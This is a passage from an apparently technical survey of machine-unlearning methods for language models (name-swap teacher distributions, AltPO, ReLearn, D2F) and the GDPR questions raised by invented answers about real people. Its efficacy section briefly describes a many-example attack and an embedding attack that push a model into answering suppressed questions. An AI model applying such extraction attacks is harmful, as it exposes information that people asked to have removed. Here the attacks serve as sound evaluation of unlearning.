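| One substitute, other improvements included | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Twenty substitutes | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Gradient ascent's 0.69 in the last column is questionable. Its answers were almost entirely gibberish, and GPT-4 had only two categories, so it apparently classified much of the gibberish as ignorance. The quality ratings also depend on the judge. With Llama 3.1 as the judge, NPO's rating rose from 0.16 to 0.55, and the advantage of 20 substitutes over one fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

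In these ratings, averaging improved the quality of the answers more than the rate of admitting ignorance. Liu and colleagues found that averaging had a larger effect on made-up answers when the model had to forget only two people. In their sample answers, for example, the one-substitute model was asked about the professions of Benedetto Varchi, a humanist, historian and poet, and called him a "Swiss-Italian physician, naturalist, and philosopher". The 20-substitute model apologized, said it couldn't find anyone by that name and suggested a misspelling.

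For the nearby town of Montevarchi, which grew partly through wool and silk, the 20-substitute model's answer still included both, while the one-substitute model's answer was wine. A single example is weak evidence, but the one-substitute model's error is the kind of collateral damage that targeted unlearning should avoid.

A separate experiment varied only the number of substitutes, with 30 runs for each number (five pairs of people and six lists of names). With more substitutes, there were fewer made-up answers and fewer bad runs. The same happened when the researchers used the averaged teacher distribution to answer questions directly, which is consistent with refusals coming from the averaging itself. The student showed the same behavior when answering questions, although it had trained only on encyclopedia text.

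Averaging made much less difference to how well the facts stayed hidden. These are efficacy scores out of 100 for the two-person task, where higher means less leakage:

| Method | English | Spanish | French | Many-example attack | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to act ignorant | 82.9 | 90.1 | 84.9 | 5.0 | 29.7 |
| Name swap, 2023 style | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 74.8 |
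| One substitute | 87.1 | 83.7 | 88.1 | 90.5 | 73.0 |
| Twenty substitutes | 86.4 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 75.8 |

The many-example attack puts up to 100 questions about other people, each answered normally, before the real one. The embedding attack adds optimized input vectors that push the model to begin by cheerfully agreeing to answer. Both attacks defeated the plain instruction, which does not change what the model knows. The trained models resisted them much better, though the embedding attack still lowered the 20-substitute version's score by about 11 points.

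Liu and colleagues also asked about nine of the people under other names, such as "Pepe Batlle" for the Uruguayan politician José Batlle y Ordóñez. With 20 substitutes, efficacy rose from 84.1 to 88.9 under these names. This is weak evidence of deeper forgetting, because the original model may also have known less about "Pepe Batlle", and they give no score for that model.

### Why one substitute does better on TOFU

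For TOFU, Liu and colleagues replaced book titles as well as author names. A model that had never seen a book could still guess its subject from the title, so they chose substitutes with similar meanings, such as *Slate Tales* for *Shale Stories*.

Their two versions had the best Forget Quality on the 1% and 10% splits. On the 5% split, NPO scored higher, but it had lower Model Utility and used the retain set. Most competing methods, including the 2023-style swap, failed the test on the 10% split. As in many TOFU experiments, the researchers reported results from whichever epoch had the best Forget Quality.

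Surprisingly, using one substitute came closer to the retrained model than averaging over 20 did. Averaging made the true answer and the false ones about equally likely, so many truth ratios were close to 1. The retrained model and the one-substitute model both favored particular guesses, so their ratios were more extreme. This is consistent with the analysis by Cong and colleagues, in which a flat target is right only where the retrained model's own predictions are flat.

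The two models didn't have to make the same guesses, since a model can be confidently wrong in its own way and still pass the Forget Quality test. Using one substitute gives a better imitation of a retrained TOFU model, while using 20 gives a model that more readily answers that it doesn't know. Liu and colleagues present the number of substitutes as a choice for the developer.

### Later tests

Most of this work went into building a better teacher, but Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, give a reason to worry about the student. They taught small models made-up facts and then tried several ways of removing them. One method used a KL loss to train the student toward the best possible teacher, the same model before it learned the facts. This brought the student closer to a retrained model than gradient ascent or NPO did.

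But when the researchers rephrased the facts in ways that no training loss had covered, much of the knowledge was still there. Their screening test rejected 77% to 87% of the models produced by methods that train on a loss, including KL training, gradient ascent and NPO. A perfect teacher distribution therefore doesn't guarantee that forgetting will carry over to new wording. WPU offers some evidence that it can, since its questions look nothing like the encyclopedia pages used for training. The two studies also used models of very different sizes, and none of Yang and Yeung's had more than 1.7 billion parameters.

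*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) tested the one-substitute approach on WPU with Llama 3.1 and got much worse results. The model answered that it didn't know for only 9% of the questions about the targets. Given five possible answers, it picked the right one 37% of the time, down from 74% before unlearning but well above the 20% expected from guessing. For one of the five pairs of people, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. On yes-or-no questions about a target, the model always answered yes, whether or not the suggested fact was true.

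It also failed the test that motivated targeted unlearning. When asked where Rantzau is, the model said the village was in New York State.

These results don't transfer directly to the 20-name average. Sun and colleagues describe a procedure in which the teacher writes passages about other people and the researchers then insert the target's name, whereas Liu and colleagues start from the target's own page. This difference may explain some of the gap between 9% and the 82% in the earlier study. Sun and colleagues argue that an unlimited supply of substitutes would remove the knowledge, because the model would find it easier to forget one fact than to memorize endless false ones. But within the range they tried, adding more substitute passages made the model more likely to say yes to everything.

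## Relabeling questions with plausible alternative answers

Name swapping and logit subtraction both produce a target for every token of a text. If the forget set consists of questions and answers, a developer can instead write a new answer to each question and train the model on it. This is simpler because it needs no dictionary and no alignment between two versions of a text.

### Random labels and fixed replies

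Relabeling began with image classifiers. As Mekala and colleagues recount, researchers made a classifier forget certain pictures by training it to label them randomly or to copy the outputs of a randomly initialized network. Language models need a better substitute, because a random string of words is not a sensible reply to a question, while a random label is still a possible answer for a classifier.

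The simplest replacement is a fixed reply. In *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models*, Ishibashi and Shimodaira (2023) picked five answers, such as "Rudyard Kipling", from a collection of trivia questions and relabeled 16 questions for each with "I don't know." They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a mixture of 15 relabeled questions for every 85 with correct answers. Accuracy on new questions about the five forgotten answers fell from 74% to 7%. Accuracy on other questions stayed at about 50%, but it fell to 12% when they left the correctly answered questions out of the mixture.

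They preferred a fixed reply to an invented one because an invented reply may do harm of its own. For example, a model that replaces "1234 Oak Street" with "9876 Main Street" hides the address but gives out a false one. Mekala and colleagues accepted this risk because they wanted replacements that resemble the model's normal answers.

### How AltPO works

In their method, alternate preference optimization (AltPO), the model that has to forget an answer also writes the replacements:

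1. A program shows the model a question and its true answer, and asks for another version with "some alternate plausible facts". The prompt contains no worked examples, because Mekala and colleagues found that examples biased the results.
2. The program samples five alternatives for each question, drawing tokens according to the model's own probabilities.
3. It pairs each alternative with the original answer, marking the alternative as the better of the two. The 400 questions in TOFU's 10% split give 2,000 pairs.
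4. The model trains on all the pairs twice. This takes as many steps as ten passes over the original 400 questions, the amount of training that the competing methods received.

For the question about the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the model wrote these alternatives:

| Version | Father | Mother |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU answer | Civil engineer | Unemployed |
| Alternative 1 | Florist | Renowned chef |
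| Alternative 2 | Renowned chef | Leading scientist |
| Alternative 3 | Renowned chef | Leading scientist |
| Alternative 4 | Dentist | Financial advisor |
| Alternative 5 | Renowned audiologist | Veterinarian |

Two of the five alternatives are identical, and none mentions engineering. Some samples are less varied. For a question about how the professions of another author's parents had influenced his work, four of the five alternatives combined visual art with literature. All four may draw on the original answer, which Mekala and colleagues don't print alongside them.

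The training loss comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a question $x_f$ with original answer $y_f$ and alternative $y_a$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a \mid x_f)}{\pi(y_a \mid x_f)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f \mid x_f)}{\pi(y_f \mid x_f)}$$

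Here $\pi$ is the model before unlearning, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin *m* is how much the alternative answer's log-probability has risen relative to the original answer's. It starts at zero, and the loss falls as *m* grows.

The constant β determines how soon the training pressure eases, whereas under gradient ascent it does not ease. The gradient of the loss with respect to *m* has size $2\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is 1 at the start. With β = 0.1, a value Mekala and colleagues tried, it falls to 0.24 when the margin reaches 20. For two answers of 20 tokens each, a margin of 20 could mean that each token of the alternative has gained half a unit of log-probability and each token of the original has lost half a unit.

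However, the preference loss depends only on how likely the alternative answer is relative to the original. Training could reduce the loss by making the original less likely without making the alternative more likely, so the model may not learn the alternative.

The full loss averages over the alternatives and adds a term for questions the model should still answer correctly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AltPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y_a}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}] - w_r \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_r)$$

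where $x_r$ and $y_r$ are a question and answer from the retain set and $w_r$ is a positive weight. The retain term is meant to stop the model from making things up about everyone else.

### Results on TOFU

Mekala and colleagues tested AltPO on Llama-2-7B and report averages over three runs. Each cell gives Forget Quality, then Model Utility:

| Method | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
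| Before unlearning | 0.0002 / 0.62 | about 0 / 0.62 | about 0 / 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 / 0.53 | 0.004 / 0.14 | about 0 / 0.35 |
| NPO | 0.46 / 0.57 | 0.24 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 0.60 / 0.52 | 0.18 / 0.61 | 0.37 / 0.59 |
| AltPO | 0.94 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.62 |

AltPO passed the Forget Quality test on every split without any loss of Model Utility. Its lead over NPO on the two larger splits is too small to be meaningful given the variation between AltPO's runs, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 on the 10% split and 0.17 on the 5% split. AltPO had a clearer advantage in coherence, with answers that made sense far more often than NPO's. On the newer Llama-3.2-3B, AltPO scored 0.51 on the 10% split and NPO scored 0.12, but AltPO's runs varied even more.

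The comparison with "I don't know" is more informative, because that method uses the same loss with a different preferred answer. The lower scores support the paper's argument that learning a stock refusal does more damage.

Later researchers disagree about how good AltPO is. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) calls it more advanced than NPO because it gives the model an explicit answer to prefer. Dorna and colleagues, who include AltPO's two lead authors, added it to OpenUnlearning but ranked SimNPO, a variant of NPO that only suppresses the original answers, first among the eight methods they compared. They also noted limitations in the ranking procedure.

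### Training on the alternatives alone

AltPO makes the alternative answers more likely and the original answer less likely. Mekala and colleagues tested whether it needs to do both by training two versions on the alternatives alone, one with the ordinary language-model loss and the other with a preference-style loss without the original answer. The table shows the results on the 10% split. It also gives the gap *D* between the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models, estimated here from Forget Quality with the approximation in *Temper-Then-Tilt*.

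| Training | Forget Quality | Approximate gap *D* | Model Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Alternatives only, ordinary loss | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Alternatives only, preference-style loss | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Alternatives up and original down, ordinary loss | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

Training on the alternatives alone failed the test by a wide margin. It closed less than a quarter of the gap to the retrained model, while AltPO closed about 85%. After this kind of training, the model keeps the old answer unless the loss also lowers that answer's probability.

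Knowledge of the original answer can survive this training. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, "civil engineer", a probability of 0.90, and "baker" and "dentist" 0.01 each. Training then raises the logit for "dentist" until its probability is 0.90. If the other logits don't change, "civil engineer" drops to 0.09 and "baker" to 0.001. The model will now usually answer "dentist", but it still gives "civil engineer" 90 times the probability of "baker".

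The truth ratio would detect this because it compares the true answer with false answers that GPT-4 wrote in advance, and few of those are likely to match the alternatives used in training. In practice, training also lowers the logit for "civil engineer", but the loss doesn't require it to fall as low as the logit for "baker".

The ablation therefore shows that the model still favored the true answer over false ones it hadn't been trained to give, but not that it still gave the true answer when asked. A developer who only reads the model's replies could conclude that replacement had worked.

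The score of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ is evidence about training on alternative answers, and a warning for any method that trains only on them. It was not measured on the 2023 Harry Potter recipe, though, and how far it applies there is uncertain. Mekala and colleagues say that their version with the ordinary loss closely matches that recipe, but the two differ in important ways. Eldan and Russinovich changed the labels within the text of the books, whereas the later version trains the model to give a new sentence in reply to a question. It also uses no anchor terms or reinforced model, and the model has to forget only invented facts from a short round of fine-tuning.

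Liu and colleagues passed the same test on the 10% split without explicit suppression, by training a model toward a teacher distribution built from name swaps. This distribution gives a probability for every possible next token, so it specifies how likely "civil engineer" should be compared with "baker", which a single written answer does not.

A model that knows the forget set may include true details in the alternative answers it writes, especially if it follows instructions poorly. Mekala and colleagues therefore also tried generating the alternatives with the base Llama-2-7B model, which had not been trained on TOFU. Forget Quality was 0.71 and Model Utility 0.64, almost the same as before. But if they used the same rewriting prompt, the base model could still read the true answer there and might have leaked details from it.

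### Fabricated biographies of famous people

At about the same time, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried a similar method on real people in *RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), a benchmark with 200 famous people as targets. The developer gets only the model and the target's name, with no forget set or retain set. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

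Jin and colleagues had the model write both true and fabricated descriptions of the target, then used DPO to train it to prefer the fabricated ones. Their method relabels whole passages, whereas AltPO relabels answers to particular questions.

These are the results for Llama-3-8B when it forgot one person at a time, averaged over 100 people. The first two columns give ROUGE scores for questions about the target and about closely related subjects. The third gives the score on general trivia. The first score should fall and the other two should stay high.

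| Method | Target | Related subjects | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| Refusal training | 33.1 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Preference for fabrications | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 |

Gradient ascent and training the model to prefer fabrications reduced knowledge of the target by the same amount, but the second method did three times as much damage to knowledge of related subjects and halved the trivia score. Jin and colleagues suggest that rewarding the model for inventing things about one person makes it more likely to invent things in general. Training only a small set of added weights prevented most of this damage, but also most of the forgetting. On Phi-3, a smaller model, the trivia score didn't change, although it was only 15.1 before training.

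Mekala and colleagues replied that the DPO baseline in RWKU had no retain term, so nothing kept the model from inventing answers about other subjects too. They also criticized the scoring, which counts lower overlap with the true answer as better without establishing how low a retrained model would score.

Ye and colleagues later ran AltPO on RWKU alongside other methods. For each one they calculated a Retain Cost, which is the accuracy lost on material the model should keep, divided by the accuracy lost on the target. On Llama-3-8B, the results were:

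| Method | Accuracy lost on target (points) | Accuracy lost on other material (points) | Retain Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 45.5 | 12.8 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 57.2 | 18.9 | 0.33 |
| Refusal training | 40.6 | 17.9 | 0.44 |
| AltPO | 64.3 | 39.4 | 0.61 |
| Preference for fabricated passages | 55.5 | 51.1 | 0.92 |
| Fabricated passages only | 29.9 | 38.9 | 1.30 |

The method in the last row uses no negative feedback, and it produced the least forgetting and the highest Retain Cost. The model lost more accuracy on material it should have kept than on the target. The same was true of Mistral-7B, with a Retain Cost of 1.60. These results are good support for the TOFU ablation because they come from other researchers, concern real knowledge from pretraining, and measure the answers the models gave.

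AltPO made Llama-3 forget more than any other method did, and it damaged the model's other knowledge much less than the older preference method. But it still did about twice as much damage as gradient ascent or NPO, which contradicts the impression from TOFU that alternative answers leave other knowledge intact.

One reason may be that the alternatives contradict one another. Ye and colleagues blame contradictory training examples for much of the damage that invented facts cause, and AltPO produces contradictions by design. For example, Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a florist in one training example and a dentist in another. Mekala and colleagues want these contradictions because they keep the model from becoming confident in any one falsehood.

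### False statements, vague answers and edited answers

Despite the ablation, some later methods use only positive targets. *LUNE* (2025) trains a small set of added weights on statements that contradict the fact to be forgotten, with many paraphrases of each. Some statements give a different answer, such as "The capital of France is Lyon," while others only deny the true one, such as "The capital of France is not Paris." Denials are a poor choice for private information, since a sentence denying that somebody lives at an address contains the address.

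*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used vague answers instead of false ones. Its new answer to a question about how to contact an invented person is that people can reach her "through conventional electronic communication channels", which fits the question without giving a false email address.

Unlike AltPO, their method also varies the questions. For each question in the forget set, the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes four kinds of variant. One changes the wording, another adds a situation, another adds noise, and the last requests different information, such as the parts of an email address. DeepSeek-V3 then writes a vague answer to each variant. Any answer that fails a further check for sensitive details goes back for rewriting.

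The program also splits the new answers into unfinished sentences and their endings, so that the model learns to be vague when completing text as well as when answering questions. Training combines this material with an equal amount of general text and with the retain set. On the retain set, an extra loss term keeps the model's predictions close to its original ones. For one benchmark, writing the data and training the model took four hours in total.

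In *Decouple to Forget*, Cong and colleagues edited the original answer instead of replacing all of it. Their method, D2F, treats a fact in the answer as sensitive only if it is not already in the question. A language model splits the answer into separate facts, and a second program, the verifier, checks whether a set of facts would reveal anything sensitive. D2F looks for a set of facts whose removal satisfies the verifier, with no fact removed unnecessarily. A language model then writes a new answer from the remaining facts.

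For example, one TOFU question is how Elvin Mammadov has contributed to fiction, and the original answer mentions LGBTQ+ themes and Azerbaijani culture. After training with D2F, the model kept his name and the sentence structure but credited him with "a broad range of cultural insights".

Unlike ReLearn, D2F also trains the model to make the original answer less likely. It uses a preference loss, as AltPO does, but gives extra weight to the words that state the sensitive facts. Preparing the data takes two calls to an external language model for each question.

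Both teams scored a model's replies with two measures. The forgetting rate is the share of replies that either mention few of the key names and details in the true answer or contradict it. The retention rate is the share of replies to other questions that include enough of those details without contradicting the true answer. These are the figures for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 10% split:

| Method | Who ran it | Forgetting rate | Retention rate |
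|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Xu and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| ReLearn | Xu and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| NPO | Cong and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| ReLearn | Cong and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| D2F | Cong and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Cong and colleagues conclude that D2F best balances forgetting and retention, but this depends on their own rerun of ReLearn. In that rerun, ReLearn forgot more and retained much less than its inventors, Xu and colleagues, had reported. By the original figures, ReLearn retains more than D2F but forgets less, so neither method is clearly better.

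ReLearn's success doesn't contradict the AltPO ablation either. The forgetting rate depends only on the model's written output, so a vague reply counts as forgetting even if the model still assigns the true answer a much higher probability than a false one. Forget Quality would detect this difference, but the main ReLearn results don't include that metric. ReLearn may also remove more knowledge than the AltPO ablation did, because it trains on many versions of each question and the ablation used only one.

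Two experiments with D2F support the result of the ablation, although they use the more lenient measure. When Cong and colleagues removed the preference loss, the forgetting rate dropped from 0.89 to 0.70 and retention hardly changed. They also tried a crude replacement, substituting the word "REDACTED" for each sensitive phrase. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers gave a forgetting rate of 0.63. A preference loss that also lowered the probability of the original answers raised it to 0.81.

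Editing answers in this way requires a verifier, software that can recognize a sensitive fact. Cong and colleagues simulated mistakes by reversing the verifier's decisions at random, and the forgetting rate was 0.83 with 10% of decisions reversed and 0.80 with 20%. Random errors may be easier to tolerate than systematic ones, such as always missing the same kind of clue. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier may miss sensitive details that are only implied.

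A month after D2F appeared, Cong and colleagues listed it in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* among the methods whose hand-designed targets generally differ from a retrained model's answers.

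## How convincing the replacement is, and what a false answer costs

A model trained with AltPO usually gives a sensible answer when asked about a forgotten author. Whether the answer is also convincing depends on what "convincing" means. At least five properties are involved, and an answer can have some of them and lack others:

| Property | What it requires | An answer that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
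| Fluency | The text reads as normal language | "hh alloof. hopefully.", when asked what Elvin Mammadov's father did for a living |
| Fit | The answer responds to the question and doesn't contradict it | Hina Ameen writes "in the genre of Ameen" |
| Steadiness | The model gives compatible answers when the question comes up again | Harry Potter's best friends are a talking cat and a dragon after one prompt, and Sarah and Emily after another |
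| Confidence | The model gives its answer a high probability | An occupation that barely beats four others |
| Likeness to retraining | A retrained model could well have given the answer | "I don't know", where the retrained model would have guessed |

The first two examples come from models that Mekala and colleagues unlearned with refusal training and gradient ascent.

The Harry Potter model's answers were fluent but inconsistent. It called Harry Potter "a British actor, writer, and director", which is a reasonable answer about an unknown man. But when Eldan and Russinovich gave it the start of a list of the major characters, it placed Snape in the television comedy *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. A reader might accept either answer alone, but the two don't fit together. This inconsistency doesn't violate the retraining standard, since a retrained model that makes up an answer may well make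 up a different one next time.

Some of the model's invented answers include a true detail. Asked which creature guards the vaults at Gringotts Bank, the model attributed the bank to a "Harry Roper" series but correctly said that a dragon guards them. Anyone skimming such replies could take the strange title as a sign of forgetting and miss the leaked fact. In another reply, the model leaked the name of Hogwarts but attributed the school to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough, who is a real novelist. Even a model that has only been made to forget a fictional character can therefore make false claims about a living person.

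### Measuring fluency and fit

Because Forget Quality ignores the model's written replies, Mekala and colleagues added two measures that use them.

Forget Utility is the share of replies to forget-set questions that GPT-4o mini judges to be sensible and consistent with the question. A reply scores 0 if it is gibberish or contradicts the question, for example by changing the person's name. A plausible false answer scores 1, as does a coherent refusal. The judge scores each reply separately, so Forget Utility doesn't measure whether replies agree with each other. A model could call someone's father a dentist in one reply and an actor in the next, and both replies could score 1.

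Cleanness Indistinguishability compares the unlearned model's replies with the retrained model's. A small classifier estimates the probability that each reply isn't gibberish. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' distributions of these probabilities, and the score is the p-value. As with Forget Quality, a value above 0.05 means the test finds no significant difference between the models.

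These are the results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 10% split:

| Model | Forget Quality | Forget Utility | Cleanness Indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | about 0 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | about 0 | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.20 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.65 | about 0 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

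NPO and AltPO look equally good on Forget Quality, but only AltPO gives replies that people could use. When asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the NPO model produced a jumble of word fragments and slashes. (Mekala and colleagues also give NPO's Forget Utility as 0.52 in their ablation table, with the same Forget Quality and Model Utility. Even that is far below AltPO's score.)

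Forget Utility means little by itself. The original model scored 1.00 because true answers are sensible too. Gradient ascent scored 0.97, but its Forget Quality was about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the model had hardly moved toward the retrained one. The preference-style version trained on alternatives alone scored 0.95, above AltPO, although it still preferred the true answers.

A low Cleanness Indistinguishability value can reflect a difference in style rather than gibberish, since the original model failed this test even though all its replies were sensible. AltPO passed the test on one model but clearly failed it on Llama-3.2-3B, where its Forget Utility was again 0.86 but its Cleanness Indistinguishability fell to about 0.00003.

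According to Mekala and colleagues, AltPO never produced nonsense, and the replies that lost marks had slightly altered the person's name. The gibberish classifier can't detect this error, because a sentence about the wrong person is still clean text.

### Whether an odd answer reveals the removal

Odd replies matter for privacy as well as usefulness. If a model answers normally about 180 authors and oddly about 20, anyone can guess that someone tried to remove those 20. Mekala and colleagues warn that this could help with membership inference, in which an attacker works out from a model's behavior whether particular data were in its training set. They didn't carry out such an attack, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how easily someone could notice that something was wrong.

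TOFU has 20 questions about each author. If each AltPO reply has a 0.86 chance of being sensible, independently of the others, then the chance that all 20 are sensible is

$$0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$$

Someone who asked every question about one forgotten author would therefore see at least one odd reply about 95% of the time, whereas the retrained model gave none. The errors may cluster around a few difficult names, which would make some forgotten authors easier to spot than others. Even so, a model can pass both statistical tests and still show signs of unlearning to someone who asks enough questions.

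Refusals can reveal that knowledge was removed, even when the model's answers are coherent. On the 1% split, the model trained to prefer "I don't know" had a perfect Forget Utility, but its Cleanness Indistinguishability was only about 0.000007. Its refusals stood out because the retrained model confidently made up answers to the same questions.

A plausible invention hides the removal best when nobody expects the model to know the answer. Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father could have had any job, so a wrong one wouldn't stand out. But most people know who Harry Potter is, so calling him an actor reveals the removal as clearly as gibberish would. Even a perfect invention looks suspicious to an observer who has a copy of the model from before unlearning and can compare the two sets of replies.

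How convincing the replacement needs to be depends on whether the removal is secret. Eldan and Russinovich announced theirs in their paper's title. But a person who has asked a company to delete embarrassing information may not want the model's answers to reveal that there was something to delete.

### More alternatives, less confidence

Mekala and colleagues tested whether training on several alternatives makes the model less confident by varying the number per question. They measured self-confidence, the probability that the model gives its own replies on the forget set. The gap *D* in this table is again an estimate from Forget Quality:

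| Model | Forget Quality | Approximate gap *D* | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0 | 0.89 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| AltPO, 1 alternative | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| AltPO, 2 alternatives | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| AltPO, 5 alternatives | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| AltPO, 10 alternatives | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.65 |

As the number of alternatives increases, self-confidence falls steadily, while Forget Quality rises and then drops. The large drop corresponds to only a small change in the gap, and runs of the five-alternative version varied by about 0.10. The drop may also be due to less training on each alternative. If the total amount of training stayed the same, the model saw each of ten alternatives only once, compared with ten times for a single one.

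The retrained model gave its made-up answers with high confidence, at 0.89. If the goal is to match that model, the version with one alternative has almost the right confidence, and each additional alternative moves it further away. Mekala and colleagues nevertheless count lower confidence as an improvement because they don't want the model to state falsehoods with certainty, a sensible aim but a different one from imitating retraining. Low confidence isn't always good either. NPO's confidence was 0.58, but much of its uncertainty was between different kinds of nonsense.

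### Does replacement manufacture misinformation?

A critic of replacement could argue as follows:

1. Replacement trains a model to state particular things that are false.
2. The model states them in the same tone as true things, so readers can't tell the difference.
3. Readers tend to believe what a chatbot tells them about people.
4. Some of the resulting beliefs harm the person described, the reader or somebody else.
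5. The developer could have avoided this by training the model to admit that it doesn't know.

If all five hold, replacement causes harm that the developer could have avoided.

One defence of replacement is that a retrained model would invent answers too, and Yuan and colleagues' check of a retrained model's answers supports this. The check shows that replacement may add few falsehoods compared with retraining, but it doesn't show that they are unavoidable. A retrained model also guesses, sometimes correctly, whereas a developer using AltPO prompts for answers with changed details and trains on them because they are wrong.

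Readers see the model's text and not its probabilities, so they can't tell whether training on many alternatives has lowered its confidence in any one answer. After AltPO training, the model answered the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents by saying, with no sign of doubt, that her father was a famous actor and her mother an army officer. Neither job appears in the five alternatives that Mekala and colleagues print for this question, so the model seems to have learned to invent parents' jobs rather than repeat the ones it was given. Mekala and colleagues generated replies by always taking the most likely token, which produces the same firm sentence whether the top job is much more likely than the next or only slightly more likely.

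They suggest solving this with a filter that withholds answers the model is unsure of, but they didn't test one. A simple filter could easily miss the problem, because most words in a sentence are predictable even when the fact is a guess. Suppose that a reply has 20 tokens. The model gives 19 of them a probability of 0.99 each, and the token that names the job a probability of 0.20. The average probability per token, taken as a geometric mean, is

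$$(0.99^{19} \times 0.20)^{1/20} \approx 0.91$$

This looks like high confidence, although the model is choosing among about five jobs. A useful filter would have to find and check the words that state the fact, and still let through true answers that the model is unsure of.

Even a perfect filter would give users a refusal instead of the invented answer, so the system would no longer behave like a retrained model that guesses. Anyone who runs the released weights could also leave the filter out. Whoever proposes a filter is in effect conceding that an invented answer is useful for training but shouldn't reach users.

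The argument is weakest where false beliefs do little harm, such as the belief that Harry Potter's best friend is a talking cat. It is much stronger for false beliefs about real people. A taskforce of European data protection authorities that examined ChatGPT in 2024 supports the claim that readers believe chatbots. Hummel (2024), in *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*, quotes the taskforce's finding that users are likely to take ChatGPT's outputs as "factually accurate", including outputs about individuals, whether or not they are accurate.

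### The law on false statements about real people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, also applies in Norway. Its accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), requires organizations that process personal data to keep the data accurate and take every reasonable step to ensure that inaccurate data "are erased or rectified without delay".

In a complaint to Norway's data protection authority, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb (2025) reported that a Norwegian man with no public profile had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number of sons. Replacement answers can mix true and false details in the same way, because they keep the name and much of the surrounding context but change a fact.

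The complaint asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" its model so that it gives accurate results about him. Training the model to give a different invented biography, even a flattering one, would not satisfy that request.

OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, from before it had online search. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepts that ChatGPT no longer produces the murder story but objects that the false data may still be in the model.

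That objection goes back to a complaint noyb filed in Austria in April 2024 about a public figure's incorrect date of birth. Christakis, in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR*, presumes that the public figure was noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. Noyb argues that the GDPR covers data inside a system as well as data shown to users. If regulators agree, a developer who trains a model to give a new answer would also have to show that the old one is gone.

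The European taskforce's findings partly support noyb's position. The taskforce accepted that warnings to users are useful, and Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes its requirement that providers tell people the text may be "biased or made up". But the taskforce did not consider such warnings enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. Its views were preliminary, and William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* describes them as early indications of where regulation might go.

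It is also uncertain whether an invented statement about somebody is personal data. Jansen called this the harder question in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) and wrote that the answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. On that view, a replacement becomes riskier as it becomes more convincing. A reply that gives a real woman a dragon for a best friend would probably count as fiction, but one that gives her father an ordinary job looks factual, and AltPO trains models to give answers that look factual.

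No final ruling has settled the matter. Jansen reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling the Norwegian complaint. In March 2026, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counted only one final GDPR decision about the period of ChatGPT's launch, an Italian fine of €15 million. A court in Rome had just annulled it. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction and didn't examine the alleged violations.

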